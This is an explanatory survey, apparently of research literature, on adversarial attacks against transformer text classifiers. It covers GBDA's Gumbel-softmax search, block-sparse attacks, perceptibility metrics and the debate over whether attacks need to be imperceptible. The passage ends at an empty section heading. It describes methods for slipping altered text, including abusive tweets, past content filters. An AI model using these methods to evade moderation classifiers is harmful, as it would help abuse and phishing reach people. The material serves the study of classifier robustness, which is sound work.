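# Sentence-level attacks on transformer text classifiers that optimise for being hard to notice

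## Adversarial sentences and the measures of how noticeable they are

A text classifier sorts text into a fixed set of classes, such as spam and legitimate mail, or positive and negative reviews. Many current classifiers are transformers, the family of neural networks behind modern language models. An adversarial example is an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it, although it labelled the original correctly and the true label has not changed. Researchers call the model under attack the victim classifier.

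Some attacks also search for changes that people will not notice. The search can cover thousands of candidate sentences for a single input, too many for people to judge individually. The attacks therefore rely on perceptibility metrics, which are automatic scores meant to estimate how noticeable a change is. These scores are quick to compute, but all of them misjudge some kinds of change, and some of these errors can be shown with a four-word sentence.

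### What the attacker can see

A transformer classifier starts by cutting the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, where each vector changes according to the tokens around it. At the end comes one score per class, known as a logit. With $K$ classes, a text $x$ yields a vector $\phi(x)$ of $K$ logits, and the predicted label is the class with the highest:

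$$h(x) = \arg\max_k \phi(x)_k$$

Suppose the classifier correctly gives $x$ its true label $y$, so $h(x) = y$. The attacker wants an $x'$ with $h(x') \neq y$. In *Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks against Text Transformers*, Guo, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2021) also require that a typical person would still label $x'$ correctly.

How hard this is depends on the attacker's access to the model. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) defines the white-box setting as one in which the attacker knows the model's internals and training data. This attacker can compute gradients, which show how to change the input vectors slightly to raise the classifier's error. In the black-box setting, the attacker knows neither the internals nor the training data but can query the classifier by sending it a text and reading the output.

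"Black-box" can mean that an attacker sees the classifier's score for each class or only the predicted class. Many published attacks assume access to the scores, including TextFooler, a widely used word-substitution attack. *Elephant in the Room* (Xu, Zhong and colleagues, 2020) describes how TextFooler leaves out each word in turn and records how the scores change. The attack then goes through the words in order of their effect, swapping in similar words until the label flips. When only the predicted class is visible, an edit that almost flipped the label produces the same output as one that did nothing.

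Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?*, argue that label-only access is the realistic case, since a person posting to a moderated site learns only whether the post went through. They reran several established attacks under that rule against BERT, a transformer that Google released in 2018. The attacks did worse than in their original papers. On a collection of unreliable news articles, a method named BERT-Attack averaged almost 4,000 queries and had an attack success rate of 7%. (The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified texts for which the attack finds a misclassified version that meets its constraints.)

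### Why no edit to a text is invisible

The idea that an adversarial change should be invisible comes from work on images. A picture is a grid of numbers, and an attacker can shift all of them by amounts too small to see. The altered image $x'$ stays within a small distance $\epsilon$ of the original $x$, so that $\|x - x'\|_p \le \epsilon$, and $\epsilon$ can be as small as one likes. In the standard example, faint noise changes a classifier's prediction from "panda" to "gibbon" while the picture still looks like the same panda. Xu and colleagues point out that an image attack only needs to produce a wrong prediction and a close visual match, because a picture that looks the same has the same true label.

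Text has no such ball of imperceptible changes, because the smallest possible edit is a whole character, which readers can see. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) notes that two different strings are never entirely indistinguishable. A small edit can also change the correct label. Replacing "good" with "tolerable" leaves a review looking much the same but can reverse its verdict. Xu and colleagues add that the task becomes trivial without a separate rule about labels, because an attacker could replace "amazing" with "awful" and count the classifier's correct change of answer as a success.

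Researchers have replaced invisibility with several requirements, and it helps to distinguish them because a text can meet one and fail another. Morris and colleagues illustrate most of them with a line of Shakespeare, "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?"

- **Same meaning.** "A winter's day" is perfect English and fails.
- **Same true label**, or label preservation. This usually follows from meaning, but not always. If the task is to tell Modern from Early Modern English, replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning and changes the correct answer.
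- **Fluency.** "Shall I compares thee" keeps the meaning and breaks the grammar.
- **No suspicion.** "Am I gonna compare thee to a summer's day?" is fluent and means the same, yet a reader may well suspect that someone has tampered with the line.

They also list character-level overlap with the original as a separate constraint, which is useful mainly when the attacker is willing to misspell words.

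Suspiciousness is how strongly a reader who sees only the altered text believes that a computer changed it. Adversarial closeness is how similar a reader finds the altered text to the original when shown both. Real victims of an attack almost never have the original, so suspiciousness usually matters more. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans* (Tonni, Faustini and Dras, 2025) gives the example of a film review that begins "graced with the kind of social texture and realism". One attack changes "graced" to "gaced", which a reader could take for a typo. TextFooler's version begins "complied with the kind of social textures and lifelike", which is much harder to mistake for human error. A spelling mistake can therefore make a text less fluent without raising much suspicion. Suspicion also depends on context. Morris and colleagues observe that a sentence that passes in a kindergartner's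 homework may look odd in an academic paper.

The term "sentence-level attack" has two senses. Chen and colleagues use it for attacks that paraphrase the original, changing its syntax, style or domain. It can also mean an attack that may change single words or tokens but scores every edit by its effect on the whole sentence. The attack of Guo and colleagues, for example, picks tokens and uses a language model to evaluate the resulting sentence. Swapping tokens leaves most of the text unchanged, so a bad choice tends to stand out against its surroundings. A paraphrase may drift in tone even if no single word is odd. Tonni and colleagues exclude one paraphrasing attack from their study because it can turn a social-media post into biblical prose, which would be out of place in an online review.

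### The metrics and what they leave out

**Perplexity** measures how improbable a text is under a language model. For a text of $n$ words, *Constraints First* (2023) gives it as

$$PPL(w_1 \dots w_n) = \sqrt[n]{\frac{1}{P(w_1 w_2 \dots w_n)}}$$

where $P$ is the probability that the model assigns to the whole sequence. If every word had a probability of one in ten given the words before it, the perplexity would be 10. Researchers take low values as a sign of fluency, very often with GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Some attacks use the negative log-likelihood instead,

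$$NLL(x) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(w_i \mid w_1 \dots w_{i-1}),$$

which carries the same information: divide it by $n$, take the exponential, and the result is the perplexity.

Neither formula includes the original sentence, so perplexity cannot measure a change of meaning. The $n$-th root also makes perplexity less sensitive to a single odd word in a longer text. Suppose an attack replaces one word with another that is a thousand times less probable, and nothing else changes. Perplexity rises about fourfold in a five-word sentence but only about 7% in a hundred-word review, although a reader may notice the word just as easily in both.

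Perplexity is unreliable even as a measure of fluency. Chen and colleagues built an attack from crude tricks such as inserting stray spaces, swapping letters and adding irrelevant words at the end. It broke the grammar more severely than established attacks did, yet its texts scored as more fluent by perplexity. They suspect that the language model had been trained on so much informal writing that it assigned mangled text a high probability. Other automatic measures of fluency have failed more plainly. Xu and colleagues tried a BERT model fine-tuned to predict whether a sentence is acceptable English, and it rated word salad as very acceptable.

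**Cosine similarity of sentence embeddings** compares the adversarial text with the original. An encoder such as Google's Universal Sentence Encoder (USE) turns each text into a vector with a fixed number of dimensions, and the score is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Raina and Gales (2023), in *Sample Attackability in Natural Language Adversarial Attacks*, write the corresponding distance as $1 - \mathbf{h}^T\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$, where $\mathbf{h}$ and $\tilde{\mathbf{h}}$ are the two vectors scaled to length one. Because a single vector represents the whole text, changing one decisive word can have little effect on the score if the other words stay the same. The score also does not separately measure grammar or how natural the text sounds.

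**BERTScore** compares the texts token by token. A transformer produces a vector for each token in its context, $\mathbf{v}_1 \dots \mathbf{v}_n$ for the original and $\mathbf{v}'_1 \dots \mathbf{v}'_m$ for the altered text. In the version that Guo and colleagues use,

$$R_{BERT}(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i \max_{j} \mathbf{v}_i^{T} \mathbf{v}'_j$$

The score matches each token of the original with its best match in the altered text, and the weights $w_i$, which add up to one, give rare words more influence. The sum includes only the original's tokens, so a token that the attacker adds can lower the score only by shifting the context vectors of its neighbours.

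BLEURT, which Google researchers published in 2020, is a BERT model fine-tuned on human ratings of machine translations. Given a reference text and a candidate, it predicts how a person would rate the candidate. This brings it closer to human judgement than a fixed formula, but the raters were not asked whether a text looked tampered with, and translation systems make different errors from those an attack searches for.

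**Edit distance**, or Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one string into another. "Hello" is one edit from "Hallo" and two from "Haloo". Attacks usually count edits to characters, but sometimes to tokens. **The share of words changed** is a cruder measure. *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* (2021) calls it the modification rate and defines it as the percentage of words in the altered text that differ from the original. Neither measure accounts for which words are changed.

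### Two small sentences that break them

In *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024) computed a GPT-2 perplexity of 137 for "This film is good", 237 for "This film is bad" and 1,045 for "This film is goodd". Guo and colleagues give the other hard case, inserting "not", which is a single edit when counted in tokens but can reverse a sentence's meaning. The table compares these cases, with edits counted by the definitions above.

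| Altered version of "This film is good" | Meaning kept? | Character edits | Share of words changed | GPT-2 perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| This film is goodd | yes | 1 | 1 in 4 | 1,045 |
| This film is bad | no | 3 | 1 in 4 | 237 |
| This film is not good | no | 4 | 1 in 5 | no published figure |

An attack that minimised perplexity would keep "bad" and reject "goodd", although only "bad" changes the meaning. Abad Rocamora and colleagues conclude that perplexity is a poor measure of imperceptibility and warn against using it as one. They have an interest in this conclusion because their own attack changes characters and so scores badly on perplexity, and a single typo affects perplexity most in sentences as short as these four-word examples. But perplexity's failure to track meaning does not depend on sentence length. The share of words changed is the same for "goodd" and "bad", and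 it is lowest for the insertion of "not". Edit distance in characters puts the three changes in the right order, but only by chance, since changing one character can also turn "now" into "not".

Adding a similarity score ought to help with "bad", but "not" is harder. Every token of the original is still in the altered sentence and can match itself, so BERTScore depends entirely on how far the new word shifts its neighbours' vectors. Xu and colleagues give up on automating the check of whether a text has kept its label, which they hold is inherently a human decision.

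Any metric that is a neural network may have adversarial examples of its own. *Second-Order NLP Adversarial Examples* (2020) looks for them by attacking the constraints directly. Gilmer and colleagues connect adversarial examples with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. An attack that searches for low perplexity or high similarity optimises for its own metrics, so a score that tracks human judgement on ordinary text may not track it on the texts the attack finds.

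### Four ways to use a metric in the search

Let $\ell(x', y)$ be an adversarial loss, which falls as the classifier gets closer to a mistake. A common choice is the true class's logit minus the highest other logit. Let $\rho(x, x')$ be a perceptibility metric, where higher values mean a more noticeable change.

A **threshold** makes the metric a hard constraint, one that every candidate must pass to count at all:

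$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(x, x') \le \epsilon$$

The measured success rate then depends on the threshold $\epsilon$. When Morris and colleagues raised TextFooler's similarity thresholds to a level at which people agreed that the meaning was preserved, and added a grammar checker, the attack's success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. Success rates from papers with different thresholds are therefore not comparable. The threshold also only filters candidates, so one that barely passes counts as much as one that passes easily.

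A **weighted penalty** makes it a soft constraint, which a gain elsewhere can outweigh:

$$\min_{x'} \ \ell(x', y) + \lambda\, \rho(x, x'), \qquad \lambda > 0$$

If the metric is differentiable, as BERTScore and the log-likelihood are, a white-box attacker can follow the gradient of the whole sum. But the sum does not rule out any level of noticeability, because a large enough drop in $\ell$ can offset any increase in $\rho$.

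A **reward that drops to zero on a violation** suits attacks that train a text generator. The generator writes a candidate, receives a reward, and training makes high-reward outputs more likely. With several metrics $\rho_i$, and $s(x', y)$ for how far the candidate pushes the classifier away from the true label, the reward is

$$r(x, x') = \begin{cases} s(x', y) & \text{if } \rho_i(x, x') \le \epsilon_i \text{ for every } i \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

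Here, a generator cannot earn more reward by sacrificing grammar to fool the classifier, as it can when the rewards are added up. By comparison, *Adversarial Attack and Defense of Structured Prediction Models* (2020) uses negative perplexity and BERTScore directly as rewards. However, a near miss earns the same zero reward as gibberish, so a generator that starts far from the permitted region gets no indication of how to improve and may learn very little.

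A **separate objective** avoids combining the two quantities:

$$\min_{x'} \ \big(\ell(x', y),\ \rho(x, x')\big)$$

Normally, no single candidate sentence is best at both fooling the classifier and escaping notice. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on one, and the search keeps every candidate that no other dominates. The attacker can then choose between a sentence that fools the classifier more reliably and one that is harder to notice.

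Two invented candidates show how much the form matters, even when the classifier, metric and sentences stay the same. Candidate A has a loss of 0 and a noticeability of 0.3; B has a loss of 0.2 and a noticeability of 0.1. A threshold of 0.2 excludes A, and a reward with the same limit gives A nothing. With a penalty, the candidate with the lower total wins, which is A when $\lambda = 0.5$ (0.15 for A, 0.25 for B) and B when $\lambda = 2$ (0.6 for A, 0.4 for B). Treating loss and noticeability as separate objectives keeps both candidates.

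### Does the change have to be hard to notice at all?

All these methods assume that an attacker has a reason to go unnoticed. The survey *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) says practical attacks should make changes that people cannot perceive and that preserve grammar and meaning. Raina and Gales also call imperceptibility necessary.

Gilmer and colleagues had raised doubts in 2018, mostly with images and video in mind. In one of their examples, a person illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match and has to get past software that recognises the broadcast. The streamer can crop the picture or film a television screen. Viewers notice the changes but do not mind, because they also want the stream to evade detection. For text, Morris and colleagues suggest the example of illegally shared PDFs, whose readers also know about the alterations and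 do not care.

Chen and colleagues extended this into a general argument against requiring attacks to be hard to notice. Someone who wants to send an abusive message past a filter needs it to get through and be understood, but it doesn't matter how odd it looks. In their example, a word-substitution attack disguises a crude sentence by turning "place" into "topographic" and "toaster" into "wassailer", which leaves it almost meaningless. A real-world attacker puts a space in the middle of the swear word and adds "peace peace peace" at the end, and the insult is still clear. They therefore rank success, preserved meaning and few queries above small changes and good prose as goals for the attacker.

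Their experiment on hateful and offensive tweets supports this. With access only to the classifier's predicted labels, their crude attack succeeded 72% of the time and used about 19 queries, while TextFooler succeeded 10% of the time and used 78. Human annotators scored how well the abusive meaning survived, with 2 as the maximum. The crude attack scored 1.98, TextFooler 0.87 and BERT-Attack 0.35. Another attack that scrambles characters succeeded more often (85%) but scored only 1.03 for meaning.

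Software might still catch conspicuous edits, however readers judge them. The 2019 survey notes that grammar checkers catch invalid words, and a defender can also install a detector, a program that tries to tell altered inputs from ordinary ones. It is unclear how much protection spelling-based defences offer. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested one that held their character attack to a 1% success rate, as long as the attack obeyed restrictions such as inserting only lower-case English letters. When they dropped just that letter restriction, the rate rose to 98%. Another defence, a spelling corrector, changed "ch rming" in a film review to "cold running".

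Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the argument from abuse does not apply to every kind of text, because spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Their critics build on this point. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) argue in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* that fake news and phishing have to get past the filter and then convince a person, which an altered news story about a "Donald Hobo" will not do. Tonni and colleagues add that a fake review is worthless if shoppers dismiss it as machine-made, and that people who receive phishing emails have often been trained to look for clumsy language.

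The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both require an attack to preserve the sentence's meaning. Whether the change must also go unnoticed depends on whether the reader is an accomplice, as with the boxing match, or the person the attacker wants to deceive. Optimising for being hard to notice makes sense when the reader is the target, but experiments seldom test that situation. Chen and colleagues object that most attack papers use tasks such as sentiment analysis, where it is hard to say who the attacker would be. The same objection applies to Dyrmishi and colleagues on the other side, who use phishing and fake news to make their case but surveyed their readers on film and business reviews.

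## GBDA: gradient descent on fluency and similarity penalties

GBDA (Gradient-based Distributional Attack) is a white-box attack that Guo and colleagues published in 2021 while at Facebook AI Research. It adds two weighted perceptibility penalties to the adversarial loss, one for improbable language and one for lost meaning, then lowers the total by gradient descent. Most text attacks at the time, such as TextFooler, worked by trial and error, whereas a gradient gives information about every possible replacement at once. But gradient descent relies on small, continuous changes, which are not possible between discrete words.

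### A table of probabilities in place of a sentence

GBDA gets round this by searching for a probability distribution over sentences. For a text of $n$ tokens and a vocabulary of $V$ tokens, it keeps a matrix $\Theta$ with $n$ rows and $V$ columns, one row for each position in the text. The softmax function turns each row into probabilities that add up to one:

$$(\pi_i)_j = \frac{\exp(\Theta_{i,j})}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp(\Theta_{i,v})}$$

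Here $(\pi_i)_j$ is the probability of token $j$ at position $i$. Drawing one token from each $\pi_i$ produces a sentence, and the entries of $\Theta$ can change by arbitrarily small amounts.

Guo and colleagues initially set the entry for the original token in each row to 12 or 15 and every other entry to zero. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,500 tokens, so a value of 12 gives the original token a probability of about 84%, and 15 gives it about 99%. The search therefore starts near the original sentence and shifts probability towards replacements that lower the total loss.

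The matrix seems far larger than the task needs. It has about 1.3 million entries for a 43-token news item, although the finished text often differs from the original in only a few places. Its rows are also independent, so if a new noun needs a new verb to go with it, the matrix can make each change likely but cannot make one depend on the other.

### The Gumbel-softmax relaxation

A transformer normally looks up one vector $\mathbf{e}(j)$ for each token $j$. GBDA feeds it a weighted average instead:

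$$\mathbf{e}(\pi_i) = \sum_{j=1}^{V} (\pi_i)_j \, \mathbf{e}(j)$$

A row that gives "good" 70% and "fine" 30% produces a weighted average of the two words' vectors. The classifier can process this average, although no real text would produce it. Optimising only such averages could therefore produce a blend that fools the classifier when neither word does. Sampling actual tokens would avoid this problem, but it gives no usable gradient, because a slight change to $\Theta$ usually leaves the sampled token unchanged and occasionally swaps it for another.

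The Gumbel-softmax distribution, a technique from 2016, is a compromise between the two:

$$(\tilde{\pi}_i)_j = \frac{\exp\big((\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j})/T\big)}{\sum_{v=1}^{V} \exp\big((\Theta_{i,v} + g_{i,v})/T\big)}$$

Each $g_{i,j}$ is random noise, computed as $-\log(-\log u)$ from a number $u$ drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. With this noise, the token with the largest $\Theta_{i,j} + g_{i,j}$ is an exact draw from the probabilities $\pi_i$. The temperature $T$ controls how closely the output approaches that single token.

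Suppose a row holds 2 for "good", 1 for "fine" and 0 for "poor", giving probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Adding noise of −0.3, 1.2 and 0.1 gives 1.7, 2.2 and 0.1, so this draw picks "fine". At $T = 1$ the formula gives weights of 0.35, 0.58 and 0.07, which is still a blend. At $T = 0.1$, "fine" has a weight of 0.993. With the noise fixed, the weights change smoothly with $\Theta$, so gradients can pass from the classifier's output back to the matrix. GBDA averages over ten noisy draws at each step and takes 100 steps.

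### The three terms of the objective

The adversarial loss is the margin loss,

$$\ell(x', y) = \max\Big(\phi(x')_y - \max_{k \ne y} \phi(x')_k + \kappa,\ 0\Big),$$

which reaches zero once the logit of a wrong class exceeds that of the true class $y$ by $\kappa$, for which Guo and colleagues tried 3, 5 and 10. Any loss below $\kappa$ already means a wrong prediction, but with less room to spare. The spare room matters because the attack must later replace the blends with real tokens, and some of the resulting sentences will do worse. At zero this term stops contributing, and the penalties alone decide what happens next.

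The full objective is

$$\mathcal{L}(\Theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{\pi}}\big[\ell(\mathbf{e}(\tilde{\pi}), y)\big] + \lambda_{\text{lm}}\, NLL(\tilde{\pi}) + \lambda_{\text{sim}}\,\big(1 - R_{BERT}(x, \tilde{\pi})\big),$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over Gumbel-softmax draws. Both penalties accept blended vectors. For the log-likelihood, a language model predicts the next token at every position, and the penalty averages the negative log-probabilities using the weights in $\tilde{\pi}_i$.

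Only the BERTScore term compares the text with the original sentence. The two penalties also respond differently to length. The log-likelihood, unlike perplexity, is a sum over tokens, so making one token a thousand times less probable adds about 6.9 (the natural logarithm of 1,000) to the fluency penalty, however long the text is. BERTScore is a weighted average, so replacing one token generally raises the similarity penalty less in a long review than in a short sentence.

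Since every model in the objective works from the same matrix, the language model must share the victim's vocabulary. GPT-2 could serve as both victim and language model. BERT is trained to fill in blanks rather than predict text from left to right, so Guo and colleagues trained a separate language model on Wikipedia text with BERT's vocabulary. In *TextGrad*, Hou, Jia and colleagues (2022) describe the shared-vocabulary requirement as a loss of flexibility. GBDA's published code included a suitable language model for BERT but not for RoBERTa or ALBERT, so they left GBDA out of their tests on those two models.

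### How the similarity weight decides the outcome

Guo and colleagues fixed the fluency weight $\lambda_{\text{lm}}$ at 1 and used held-out data to choose a similarity weight $\lambda_{\text{sim}}$ between 20 and 200.

Take two rewrites that are equally fluent, and set $\kappa$ to 1. Rewrite A fools the classifier with a margin loss of 0 and has a dissimilarity of 0.05. Rewrite B has a dissimilarity of only 0.01, but its margin loss is 3, which means that the true class still leads by 2 logits. Leaving out the equal fluency terms, the totals are:

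| Similarity weight | Total for A | Total for B | Lower total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 | 3 + 0.5 = 3.5 | A |
| 75 | 0 + 3.75 = 3.75 | 3 + 0.75 = 3.75 | tie |
| 100 | 0 + 5 = 5 | 3 + 1 = 4 | B |

A improves the margin loss by 3 but lowers similarity by 0.04, so its advantage disappears when the similarity weight reaches 3 / 0.04 = 75. Above that weight, a sentence that the classifier still labels correctly has a lower total loss than A. At a weight of 100, a 0.01 drop in BERTScore cancels out a one-logit improvement in the margin loss. The calculation doesn't include whether a reader would notice the change in A.

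### Drawing sentences and attacking other models

After the 100 steps, GBDA draws real tokens from $\Theta$ and sends the sentence to the classifier. It stops at the first misclassification or after 100 attempts. Guo and colleagues note that an attacker could discard unnatural sentences at this stage, which would amount to a hard constraint, but they did not do so.

A classifier usually receives raw text and splits it into tokens itself, so its input can differ from the one GBDA optimised. For example, GBDA might choose the tokens "jui" and "cy" to spell "juicy", which the tokeniser then splits into "juic" and "y". This affected about 2% of tokens, and most of the altered texts still fooled the classifier. All the published accuracy figures were measured on retokenised text.

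An attacker can also optimise the matrix against one model and try sentences sampled from it on another, because the matrix can supply any number of different sentences. Guo and colleagues did this with GPT-2 as the source model, sending up to 1,000 samples per text to each new victim. The attacker needs only the victim's predicted labels, but also needs a good substitute model to optimise against. The GPT-2 classifier was trained on the same dataset as its victims, and an outside attacker may not have that data.

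### The results of 2021 and a later retest

The main comparison used AG News, a collection of news items in four classes (world, sport, business, and science and technology). Guo and colleagues attacked 1,000 items and measured BERT's accuracy afterwards. They compared GBDA with TextFooler and with two attacks, BERT-Attack and BAE, that take their substitutes from a masked language model, a model trained to fill in missing words. BERT's accuracy before any attack was 95.1%.

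| Attack on BERT, AG News | Accuracy after attack | USE similarity | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA, white-box | 2.5% | 0.82 | not reported |
| GBDA, transferred from GPT-2 | 8.8% | 0.69 | 107 |
| BERT-Attack | 10.6% | 0.63 | 213 |
| TextFooler | 12.6% | 0.57 | 357 |
| BAE | 13.0% | 0.75 | 419 |

The similarity score comes from the Universal Sentence Encoder, which is a fairer check than BERTScore because GBDA does not optimise for it. The white-box attack left the classifier with the lowest accuracy and had the highest similarity, but it used BERT's gradients, which the other four attacks did not. Of those four, the transferred attack lowered accuracy the most and used the fewest queries, but BAE had a higher similarity score.

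Guo and colleagues compared similarity weights of 10, 20 and 50 on AG News and found that higher weights produced milder changes, but these transferred less well from one classifier to another. At higher weights, the attack needed more queries to bring a new victim classifier down to the same accuracy.

Hou and colleagues reran GBDA a year later to compare it with their own attack, TextGrad. On AG News, they found that the quality of its output was very low unless the similarity weight was large, so they used 200, the top of the published range. The attack success rate against BERT was then 70%, compared with about 97% calculated from the original figures. The heavier penalty probably explains much of the gap, although the two teams may also have used different BERT classifiers and test items.

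Even at that weight, the altered news items had an average perplexity of 457 under a large version of GPT-2. TextFooler, whose search includes no perplexity penalty, averaged 487, and TextGrad averaged 303. Evidently, low perplexity under GBDA's own language model did not guarantee low perplexity under a different one. GBDA was also slow, taking 11.4 seconds per text on short film reviews, against about one second for TextFooler. Guo and colleagues had reported 20 seconds and considered that comparable to BERT-Attack.

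### What happens to the meaning

Guo and colleagues report automatic scores and selected examples, but no ratings from readers. One example is a news item about the European Union preparing for "accession talks with Turkey", which GPT-2 correctly labels as world news. GBDA changes "European Commission" to "eurozone Union" and Turkey to Barcelona. GPT-2 then labels the item as business news with 100% confidence.

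The correct label is probably still world news, since the altered text is about joining the EU, so this is a real error by the classifier. But the attack has changed the meaning. Barcelona is a city and cannot join the EU, and the headline above the altered text is still about Turkey moving closer to Brussels, so anyone who reads both lines has good reason to be suspicious.

The same item shows what the fluency penalty does. When Guo and colleagues removed only that penalty, the attack produced "Thecom Commission" and "accessrage negotiations with Turkey". Nobody would take these non-words for ordinary typing errors, but the passage still correctly says that the talks are with Turkey. The penalty made the passage more readable without making it more faithful. Both "Turkey" and "Barcelona" are plausible after "talks with", so a language model does little to keep the right one.

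Another example comes from MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. The classifier labels each pair by whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither. In this pair, the first sentence says that pesticide levels should not exceed official limits where available. The second originally reads "There is no assigned value for maximum pesticide concentration in water", and the correct label is contradiction. GBDA replaces "no" with "varying", which changes the classifier's answer to entailment.

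Guo and colleagues present this as a success and note that the replacement has the same part of speech. But "no assigned value" means there is no limit, while "varying assigned value" means there are several. The edit therefore removes the contradiction, and a careful reader might well choose entailment too. If so, the classifier was right to change its answer, and the text is not an adversarial example. The problem is the same as with "amazing" and "awful", but it is harder to notice because the edit replaces a single function word and leaves most of the sentence unchanged.

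Other published examples are more convincing. In one, "loops of worry" becomes "loops of hell" in a sentence about a man lost in them. The changed sentence arguably still follows from its partner sentence, but the classifier no longer predicts that it does. It is unknown how many of the counted successes are of each kind, and the 2.5% accuracy after the attack doesn't distinguish between them.

*Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack* (2018) did use human judges to evaluate an earlier attack that also relied on Gumbel noise. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk classified film reviews before and after alteration. Their accuracy was 7.5% lower on the altered reviews, while the neural network's fell by 25% when the attack changed two words. Some of the network's errors may therefore have been reasonable readings of reviews that the changes had made ambiguous.

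GBDA can also only replace tokens. The number of rows in $\Theta$ is fixed, so the attack cannot insert or delete tokens, and it can reorder a phrase only by overwriting every position involved. It cannot insert "not", but it can remove a negation by overwriting it, as the pesticide example shows. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that this restriction may make the results less natural. A person rewording a sentence would often add an article or drop a preposition to make a new word fit.

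### The block-sparse attack: penalising the number of changes

Nothing in GBDA's objective directly counts how many tokens have changed. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2022), in *Block-Sparse Adversarial Attack to Fool Transformer-Based Text Classifiers*, made that the penalty. Their attack has no probability matrix. It adds a vector $\mathbf{r}_i$ to the embedding of each token and minimises

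$$-\mathcal{L}_f(\mathbf{e}(x) + \mathbf{r},\, y) + \alpha \sum_{i=1}^{n} \|\mathbf{r}_i\|_2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_f$ is the classifier's own training loss and $\mathbf{e}(x)$ is the sequence of embeddings for the original text.

The second term adds up the lengths of the vectors without squaring them, which concentrates the changes in a few places. Moving one token by a distance of 1 adds 1 to the term, while moving four tokens by 0.5 each adds 2. If the lengths were squared, both would add 1. "Block-sparse" means that most of the vectors, each a block of numbers, end up at zero.

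After each gradient step, the attack replaces every shifted embedding with that of the nearest real token by cosine similarity. It starts with a high penalty weight $\alpha$ and lowers it only if it finds no adversarial example. Texts that are easy to attack are therefore changed least, and the attacker need not choose one weight for all texts. Sadrizadeh and colleagues also count an attack as failed if the USE similarity falls below a threshold, so their method combines a soft constraint with a hard one. It has no fluency penalty.

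Against GPT-2 on AG News, the newer block-sparse attack reduced accuracy to 0.4% at a similarity of 0.87, while GBDA reduced it to 6.6% at 0.90. On Yelp reviews, the block-sparse attack reduced accuracy to 1.8% at 0.87, and GBDA to 2.9% at 0.94. The block-sparse attack fooled the classifier more often on both datasets, but its texts were less similar to the originals.

Its examples have the same weakness as GBDA's. In one, the first sentence says that an amphitheatre called the Sultan's Pool stages rock concerts, and the second says that "most" rock concerts take place there. Changing "most" to "many" moves the classifier's prediction from neutral to entailment, which is arguably correct for the new sentence. A better example is a Yelp review that awards "5 stars for history, 0 for food quality and flavor". Changing the 0 to a 1 moves the prediction from negative to positive, though no reader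 would judge the review differently.

### How readable gradient-guided edits are

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that gradients are more useful for finding where a classifier is weak than for choosing words that people would accept. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) compares swaps chosen by gradient with swaps proposed by a masked language model, and describes the gradient-guided texts as mostly nonsensical and the others as much more readable.

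More readable swaps were not always less successful. Against reward models, which score chatbots' answers, the masked-language-model swaps succeeded 99% of the time after an average of 49 edits, while the gradient-guided ones succeeded 95% of the time after 94. However, the researchers judged readability themselves, and their gradient-guided swaps had no fluency penalty.

TextGrad combines the two sources of information. A masked language model generates the substitutes, and gradients determine which positions to change and which substitutes to use. *Breaking BERT* (Subedi, Shah and colleagues, 2025) attacks a BERT classifier for tweets and uses gradients only to rank the words by importance. It replaces words with synonyms that have the same part of speech, and every candidate must reach a USE similarity of 0.9.

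Under these restrictions, the attack lowered BERT's accuracy only from 80.3% to 70.3%, but it targeted only negative tweets, and Subedi and colleagues say they prioritised stealth over damage. Even so, one of their examples changes "pretty bad quality" to "awesomely iffy quality". Each new word is arguably a synonym of the one it replaces, but hardly anyone would write the phrase.

The closest test of a fluency penalty with human raters comes from machine translation. *Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (Kalikman, Sukup and colleagues, 2026) uses gradients to edit English texts so that software translates them badly. Its objective adds a weighted penalty for ungrammatical text, much as GBDA's does for improbable text. One version of the method replaces only whole words. The other can also use word fragments, and then runs 40 more steps that optimise only for lower perplexity.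 The study had thirteen annotators and included ratings of 25 original texts and their altered versions, from 1 to 5, for grammar and for plausibility as online text.

| Text | Perplexity | Grammar | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Whole-word edits | 224.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Edits followed by perplexity optimisation | 68.5 | 2.4 | 2.8 |

The texts in the last row are as fluent as the originals when measured by perplexity, but the annotators rated them far lower. Their ratings were also slightly below those of the whole-word edits, whose perplexity was three times as high. The difference in ratings between the two sets of edits is small for a study of this size, but both sets scored well below the originals.

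The comparison with GBDA is limited because Kalikman and colleagues targeted a model that predicts translation difficulty and did not require the edits to keep the original meaning. A sentence about the Iraq Study Group's report could become one about an old man insulting somebody at a market. Their findings about how perplexity behaves when a search optimises it directly still apply to GBDA. One of the perplexity-optimised texts, about diabetes treatments, contains the clause "these methods will not mince to people".

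## Rewrite and Rollback: searching under a combined score

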